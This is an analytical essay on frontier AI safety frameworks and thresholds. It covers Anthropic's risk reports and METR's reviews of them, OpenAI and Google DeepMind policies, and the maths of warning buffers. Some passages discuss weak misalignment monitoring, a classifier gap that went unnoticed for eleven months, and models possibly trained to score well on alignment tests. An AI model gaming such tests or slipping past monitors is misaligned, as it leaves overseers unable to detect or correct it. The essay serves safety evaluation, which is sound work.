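The rating for misalignment had been "very low" in February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the other changes. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models now score near the maximum on the company's best tests. The rating for known biological and chemical weapons got worse after Anthropic found a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The company had enabled those classifiers because the biology threshold required them, so a threshold can work as intended and still fail to give full protection if the safeguard it triggers is flawed.

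Outside reviewers can catch some of these problems. Anthropic must commission a review when a report covers models past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, or when the trust asks for one. Williams and Freund complained that the company would otherwise be judging its own work. Anthropic has also invited reviews before it had to, and METR has published three. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

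The second review, in October, concerned misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from the July models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

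That review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning still matters because if the "low" rating depends mostly on what the models can't yet do, it will stop being valid as they improve, and the methods that produced it may not detect when that happens.

For the third review, METR had much more access, including to internal data and staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't, but they could not settle the question even with the internal data.

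### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers' frameworks have the same basic form. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't quantify its probability.

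The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. These tests keep the idea of a buffer, which Anthropic gave up trying to quantify. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, which the other two frameworks don't treat as a main category.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have run into the same ambiguity over biology. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind reported that its Deep Think model had enough technical knowledge to reach an early-warning level for biological weapons. Like Anthropic, both companies responded to uncertainty with precaution, which suggests that the problem is the difficulty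 of measurement rather than Anthropic's wording.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Williams and Freund found a similar escape clause in Anthropic's old policy.

### Risk thresholds

None of these capability levels sets a limit on risk itself. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed such limits, called risk thresholds, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a threshold might bar an AI system from raising the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation regulators already use limits on risk. They expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

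Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to the harm people want to avoid, but also much harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable, since companies impose that risk on everyone else.

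The ransomware example shows how the conversion could work. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year and each success does $500,000 in damage, every percentage point on the success rate adds $10 million a year. If society will tolerate $20 million of extra damage a year from AI, the success rate may rise from 5% to 7%. The developer then asks experts which test tasks an AI would have to solve to raise the rate to 7%, and makes solving those tasks the capability threshold.

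Estimation error enters through the other inputs. If the damage per attack is three times the estimate, the limit is 5.7% instead of 7%. If it is a third of the estimate, the limit is 11%. But the developer faces this uncertainty when setting the threshold, months before a release, and can publish the calculation for others to criticise. Estimating the whole risk for each new model would bring the same errors into a decision made under a launch deadline.

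The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the types of threshold in a 2025 brief. Its comparison runs along similar lines:

| Threshold | What the developer must find out | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Easy to measure, and known in advance | Only loosely related to harm |
| Capability | What the model can do | Closer to the threat, and partly testable | Tests can be ambiguous or become too easy |
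| Risk | Probability and size of harm | States what people care about | Hard to estimate reliably |

A risk threshold is more practical for ransomware, which causes measurable damage every year, than for a loss of human control over AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. She finds it hard to put a confident limit on this risk even a few months ahead, so a company that adopted a numerical threshold could not reliably tell whether the risk was above or below it.

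## Does the evidence carry over to AI thresholds?

Simple rules beat fitted models only under certain conditions, and AI thresholds meet some of them. The table compares AI with the earlier cases.

| Case | Data for fitting | How near the simple default is to the best choice | Stability over time | Can the measured party game the rule? | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolios | Under 9 returns per estimate (25 assets, ten years) | Near if the assets are alike | Low | No | Lower returns or more risk, usually recoverable |
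| Averaged forecasts | As few as 5 quarters per weight | Usually near: the best weights rarely gain more than 5% in simulations | Varies: high for COVID deaths, low for cases | Hardly | Depends on who uses the forecast |
| Psychological prediction | 9 to 78 people per predictor | Near if predictors overlap and their signs are known | High: old and new cases come from the same group | Slightly | Moderate either way |
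| Walmart's sales | Up to 5.9 million sales figures per store | Near for single products, far for totals | Fairly high over 28 days | No | Unsold stock or empty shelves |
| Bank capital | 20 to 30 years of data for over 1,000 parameters | The leverage ratio does well for large banks, badly for small ones | Low | Yes | A missed failure costs far more than a false alarm |
| AI thresholds | No catastrophes, and eleven models in METR's first trend | Unknown | Low: growth has sped up | Yes | A missed danger could cost far more than a false alarm |

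Data on AI are as scarce as data on portfolios, but AI looks most like bank capital in the last three columns of the table. Buckmann and colleagues argue that regulators should care most about how bank thresholds perform at high hit rates, because the failure of a large bank does much more damage than needless scrutiny of a sound one. The same argument applies to dangerous AI.

### What AI shares with the cases that simple rules won

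Extrapolation makes the shortage of data worse. The formula pσ²/n gives the average error from estimation within the range of the data, but AI forecasters want to know what happens beyond it. Suppose eleven models came out at equal intervals and their abilities scatter around the trend with variance σ². Estimating the curve then adds this much error variance to a forecast:

| How far ahead, as a share of the record's length | Straight line (2 parameters) | Quadratic (3 parameters) |
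|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.42σ² | 1.2σ² |
| One-half | 1.0σ² | 10σ² |
| The full length | 2.1σ² | 56σ² |

At the full length, one extra parameter makes the error variance about 26 times as large. The quadratic is still the better choice if the true trend bends enough to put the straight line more than about 7σ off. But with only eleven models, that much curvature is just one standard error from zero, so a forecaster could easily miss it. This is why the curves in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* could fit the past equally well yet give dates years apart.

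A developer deciding when to start building safeguards needs a much shorter forecast. If the safeguards take six months to build and the record covers five years, the forecast only has to extend ahead by one-tenth of the record's length, and over that span the extra parameter adds little error. Disagreements about the 2030s are therefore weak evidence against using a fitted curve to decide when to start.

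Outsiders also can't check many of the inputs. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence in METR's report on Anthropic's research speed-up. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers of the public version see even less evidence, which is a reason to prefer a rule that requires fewer judgements.

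### What a threshold still has to estimate

Equal weighting does better than fitted weights because it has no weights to estimate. An AI threshold avoids much less estimation, because someone still has to choose the cut-off, measure the model's ability and work out how that ability leads to harm.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list ten assumptions behind safety plans that rely on testing, three about existing models and seven about future ones. For example, developers assume that the test tasks resemble the real danger, that testers can draw out a model's full ability, and that weaker warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of them.

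The measurement alone can be badly wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model can also have the ability and fail, so such errors mostly make models look safer than they are.

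Errors in judging how a model's abilities lead to harm can make a threshold too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Developers have mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict.

The earlier contests also scored methods by average error, which is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters predict when AI will become dangerous. The first is always three months off, early half the time and late half the time. The second is exactly right 19 times out of 20 and a year too late the other time. The second has the lower average squared error, 7.2 compared with 9 (in squared months). But a developer who starts work three months earlier than each forecast suggests will never start late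 with the first forecaster, and will start nine months late one time in 20 with the second.

Even if developers have made ten independent threshold decisions without a catastrophe, the true rate of catastrophic misses could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Barnett and Thiergart add that forecasters may never build up a long record, because AI may become dangerous within a few generations of models.

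### The growth rate inside a buffer

Developers need time to build safeguards, so they set the trigger for starting work some way below the danger level, the ability at which the safeguards must be ready. Suppose the work takes six months. Ability doubles either every seven months, about the pace that METR (2026) measured for time horizons from 2019 to 2025, or every four, which is closer to the recent pace. The warning time is then

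warning = (doublings between the trigger and the danger level) × (months per doubling)

| Trigger's distance below the danger level | Warning if ability doubles every 7 months | Warning if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 doublings (a factor of 1.8) | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 doubling (a factor of 2) | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 doublings (a factor of 2.8) | 10.5 months | 6 months |

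A developer who sets the trigger to give exactly six months' warning at the slow pace of growth gets only 3.4 months at the fast pace. A trigger one doubling below the danger level gives enough warning only if ability takes at least six months to double, and nobody fitted that six-month figure to data. A threshold with a safety buffer is therefore a forecast with an assumed growth rate.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's first policy, which aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the normal rate in an example from the company's current policy, the buffer lasts 9.8 months. At twice that pace, it lasts 4.9 months. Anthropic also planned to test after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. At either pace, the three-month limit comes first. If a model reached the alarm level just after one test, the next test would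 therefore give 6.8 months' warning at the normal pace but only 1.9 months' at the doubled pace.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to six months, because rushed tests were worse at revealing a model's abilities. In the earlier example, testing every six months can shorten the warning by up to six months. The one-doubling trigger then guarantees one month of warning at the slow pace and none at the fast pace. To guarantee six months of warning, the developer would need a buffer of 1.7 doublings at the slow pace and 3 at the fast pace.

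Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with a buffer to cover the gap between tests. Later versions leave more to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25% for explaining how it allows for improvements made after a model's main training, and asked for more detail on the forecasts behind the buffer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company may test more often or adjust its alert levels if progress is too fast for the buffer. The company still has to estimate the rate of progress to judge whether it is too fast.

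Even when a fitted forecast gets the growth rate right, it can't correct a wrong measurement of the current level. If a test shows half of a model's true ability, a developer following either rule starts the work one doubling late. The one-doubling trigger then gives no warning at either pace. A forecast with the right growth rate would have given six months of warning, but now gives only two at the fast pace, and at the slow pace the developer starts a month after the model reaches the threshold. If the test shows twice the true ability, the developer starts one doubling early under either rule.

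An error of this size is realistic. ErnestScribbler found that time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. The error cancels if the developer defines the danger level as a score on the same tests, but not if the danger level comes from the length of a real attack.

A doubling isn't always the same amount of progress. On Fithian's curve, models would probably cross a one-doubling buffer faster if it lies between 2 and 30 minutes than if it lies above 30 minutes.

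### Unequal costs

How large the buffer should be depends on the costs of acting too early and too late. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) gives the standard formula for security staff deciding whether to investigate an alert:

act if probability > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, staff should investigate any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being a real attack. People with different costs should respond differently to the same forecast. Under the simpler weather rule in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), a 10% chance of rain justifies protection that costs 5% of the possible loss, but not protection that costs 20%.

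Timing also matters for AI safeguards. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) model an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to warn of an attack now or wait for more evidence. They count a warning that leaves too little time to respond as a miss. They also assume that the crisis will eventually come, so a warning can be premature but not false.

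Their method applies to AI if ability keeps growing until it reaches the danger level. Suppose each month without safeguards after that point costs ten times as much as each month of having them too early. Moving the trigger 0.1 doublings earlier adds 0.7 months of premature safeguards if growth is slow, and removes 0.4 months of danger if growth is fast. The two effects balance when

0.7 × (chance of slow growth) = 10 × 0.4 × (chance of fast growth)

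which happens when the chance of fast growth is 15%. If it is higher, the developer should plan for the fast pace and set the trigger 1.5 doublings below the danger level. If the two errors cost the same, the developer should do so only when the chance exceeds 64%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that safety policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability is much worse than building tests for it too soon. In the example, this is right if the chance of fast growth is 15%. If the chance is 2%, a month of danger would have to be about 86 times as bad as a month of premature precautions. The recommendation also makes more sense for precautions with small downsides, such as preparing tests, than for those with large downsides, such as halting development.

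Someone therefore has to set the cost ratio by judgement too. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) finds that the right moment to close a bridge depends heavily on the costs assigned to deaths, reconstruction and traffic delays, and warns against using its threshold where those costs differ. One way to handle precautions with different costs is to set several thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

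A full decision model can require many judgements. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied theirs to the ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, which required about 776 probabilities for how the Japanese fleet might move between areas of the Pacific. They used a simple formula that gave higher probabilities to moves towards the fleet's target, rather than judging each probability separately.

### Three designs for a trigger

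A developer could combine a fixed threshold and a forecast in different ways. Three designs are:

- **Fixed buffer:** start work one doubling below the danger level.
- **Fitted forecast:** start work when the forecast puts the danger level six months away.
- **One-way trigger:** start work at the fixed buffer, or earlier if the forecast calls for it, but never later.

The table shows how many months of warning each design gives a developer who needs six. A forecast of 14 months per doubling means the forecaster expects progress to slow down.

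| Actual months per doubling | Forecast months per doubling | Fixed buffer | Fitted forecast | One-way trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 1.7 | 4 |

The fitted forecast is ideal when it is right, but it gives the least warning when the forecaster underestimates growth. A forecaster who expected a permanent plateau below the danger level would never tell the developer to start. The one-way trigger avoids these failures, but it acts too early when the forecaster overestimates growth.

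If the six rows are equally likely and a month of premature safeguards costs 1, the average costs are:

| Design | A late month costs 10 | A late month costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed buffer, 1 doubling | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Fitted forecast | 17.2 | 2.4 |
| One-way trigger | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Fixed buffer, 1.5 doublings | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The fitted forecast does badly partly because it is wrong in four of the six rows. If the penalty for each late month is 10, the forecast would have to be right about 60% of the time to match the one-doubling buffer. The one-way trigger does better than that buffer when the penalty for late months is high, and worse otherwise.

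A larger fixed buffer does best when late months are heavily penalized, because it already allows for the fastest growth in the table. Adding a forecast helps only if growth might be even faster. If ability doubled every three months, the larger buffer alone would give 4.5 months' warning, and a correct forecast could extend the warning to six months.

The one-way trigger works like the bank rule that flags a bank if any one of several ratios is too low. Adding a second reason to act can increase hits and false alarms but can't reduce either. False alarms also build up if forecasters keep updating their forecasts. If each forecast has a 10% chance of wrongly moving the trigger earlier, six independent forecasts have a 47% chance of doing so at least once. That chance would be lower if the forecasts shared data, and a developer could reduce it further by choosing the forecasting method in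 advance.

A one-way rule also prevents one form of gaming, in which a developer postpones safeguards by forecasting slow progress. Google's framework is not one-way, because the company may change an alert level after a model reaches it if the company judges that the model is still far from the dangerous ability and the risk remains acceptable. This avoids wasting effort on false alarms but leaves the decision to a company that may benefit from delay.

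Anthropic's threshold for automated research is closer to a one-way rule, since either an expected or an observed doubling in the pace of progress counts. People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That same week, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

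All three designs fail if the dangerous ability appears without earlier warning signs. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a single cause, such as a new training method, could produce the warning signs and the danger together. No buffer would then be large enough, because the tests would show nothing until the model was already dangerous. They argue that regulators should make developers justify the assumption that warning signs will come first, and that development should stop if the justification is inadequate.
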